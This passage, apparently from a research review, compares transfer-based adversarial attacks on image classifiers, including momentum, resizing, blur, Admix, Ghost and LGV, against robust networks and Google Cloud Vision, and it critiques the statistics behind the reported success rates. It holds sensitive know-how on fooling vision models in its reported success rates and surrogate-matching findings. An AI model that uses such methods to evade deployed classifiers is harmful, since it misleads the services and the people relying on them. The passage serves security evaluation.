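| TI | 43.6% | 2.3% | 83.5% | 15.6% |
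| VT | 66.8% | 1.7% | 94.8% | 12.7% |
| Admix | 77.9% | 2.5% | 98.3% | 14.2% |

At the smaller budget, Admix's lead over MI shrinks from 20 points on the standard network to one point on the robust one. Running the attacks for five times as many iterations at 16/255 raised MI on the robust network from 10.5% to 12.7% and DI from 12.1% to 14.4%.

TI is the exception to the usual ranking. In this implementation, TI also resizes the image as DI does, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the blur. At 16/255, the blur makes the attack 11 points weaker on the standard network but 3.5 points stronger on the robust one, a benefit that tests on undefended networks alone would miss.

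Models at the top of the leaderboard are even harder to fool. A large Swin transformer, trained on altered images with heavy data augmentation, changes its answer on 0.6% of MI's images and 0.9% of DI's at 4/255. TI does best of the five attacks, at 1.1%. Square, which may query the target up to 1,000 times per image, succeeds on 8.7%, and AutoAttack, the standard test with full access to the weights, succeeds on 26.0%. So the network has weaknesses within the budget, but images made with a standard surrogate hardly ever trigger them.

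Defences that resist attackers with full access to the model usually resist transfer attacks too, but one highly ranked defence is an exception. It combines the outputs of a robust network and a standard one. AutoAttack succeeds slightly less often against this combined model than against the Swin transformer, but MI succeeds more often, at 2.0%. Djilani and colleagues suspect that the standard network is responsible, because it resembles the surrogates that attackers normally use. Their claim that the trend holds at larger perturbation budgets is only partly right. MI fools the combined model more often than the plain adversarially trained ResNet50 at 4/255, but much less often at 16/255 (6.2% against 11.2%).

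### Matching the surrogate to the target

All of those attacks used surrogates with standard training. When Djilani and colleagues switched to adversarially trained surrogates, success rates against robust targets rose by an average of 6.42 percentage points, with perturbations limited to 4/255. The success rate of Ghost, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections, rose from 0.5% to 8.2% on the large Swin transformer. The rate for BASES, which uses queries to weight several surrogates, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%.

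Against an undefended ResNet50, the same switch lowered attack success by 35.19 points on average. Djilani and colleagues used one of the most robust networks available as the surrogate. The slightly robust surrogates found to attack standard networks very well had much milder training, and their advantage nearly disappeared at 4/255, so the two findings may not conflict.

They also measured the angle between gradients on 1,000 images. As the gradient-alignment account of transfer predicts, the gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard surrogates, even across very different architectures.

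The same effect appears at the larger budget. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the adversarially trained target misclassified 62.0% of images when the attack came from an adversarially trained ResNet50, 40 percentage points above its ordinary error rate. Adding momentum or resizing to attacks from the standard ResNet50 changed that target's error rate by less than one point. Tests that use only standard surrogates therefore overstate the defence's robustness.

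The LGV attack gained much less from a robust surrogate. It first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate and collects the resulting networks. Djilani and colleagues tested ten of these networks and found that all had lost their robustness, with 0% accuracy under AutoAttack. Ten Ghost variants kept 51.5% accuracy on average.

### A deployed system

According to Zhao and colleagues, *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) tested transfer against commercial machine-learning services on a large scale, but only with attacks published before 2017. Zhao and colleagues tested newer attacks on Google Cloud Vision, whose architecture and training data are secret, using 100 altered images per attack. PGD changed the top label on 55% of the images, the three gradient stabilisation methods on 59% to 63%, and the augmentation methods on 61% to 67%, with Admix highest.

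With 100 images and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} \approx 0.049$$

or 4.9 points, which makes the usual 95% margin about 10 points either way. For a difference between two attacks on separately drawn images, the margin is nearly 14. Even the largest gap here, 12 points between PGD and Admix, falls inside it. Telling MI's 61% from DI's 65% would take more than 1,000 images per attack. Pooling all eight methods gives an average of 63%, and the lead over PGD is still within the margin. The generator attacks are another matter: the best of them changed the label on 94% of images, which is far too many to be luck.

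The test shows that keeping a network's design and data secret gives little protection at this budget. It is weaker evidence about how often the service would make a harmful mistake. The service uses its own set of labels, so the researchers counted any change in the top label as a success, and a change from "dog" to "mammal" would presumably qualify. A changed label also doesn't necessarily determine what a product does next, because the product may combine several signals or involve a person. The figures describe the service as it was on the day of the test, with perturbations four times the RobustBench budget.

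The test lacks a random-noise control. It compares each answer with the service's own answer to the original photograph, so the service's ordinary error counts as zero. Random noise of the same size would also change some of those answers, and until someone measures how many, it is unclear how much of PGD's 55% comes from the attack.
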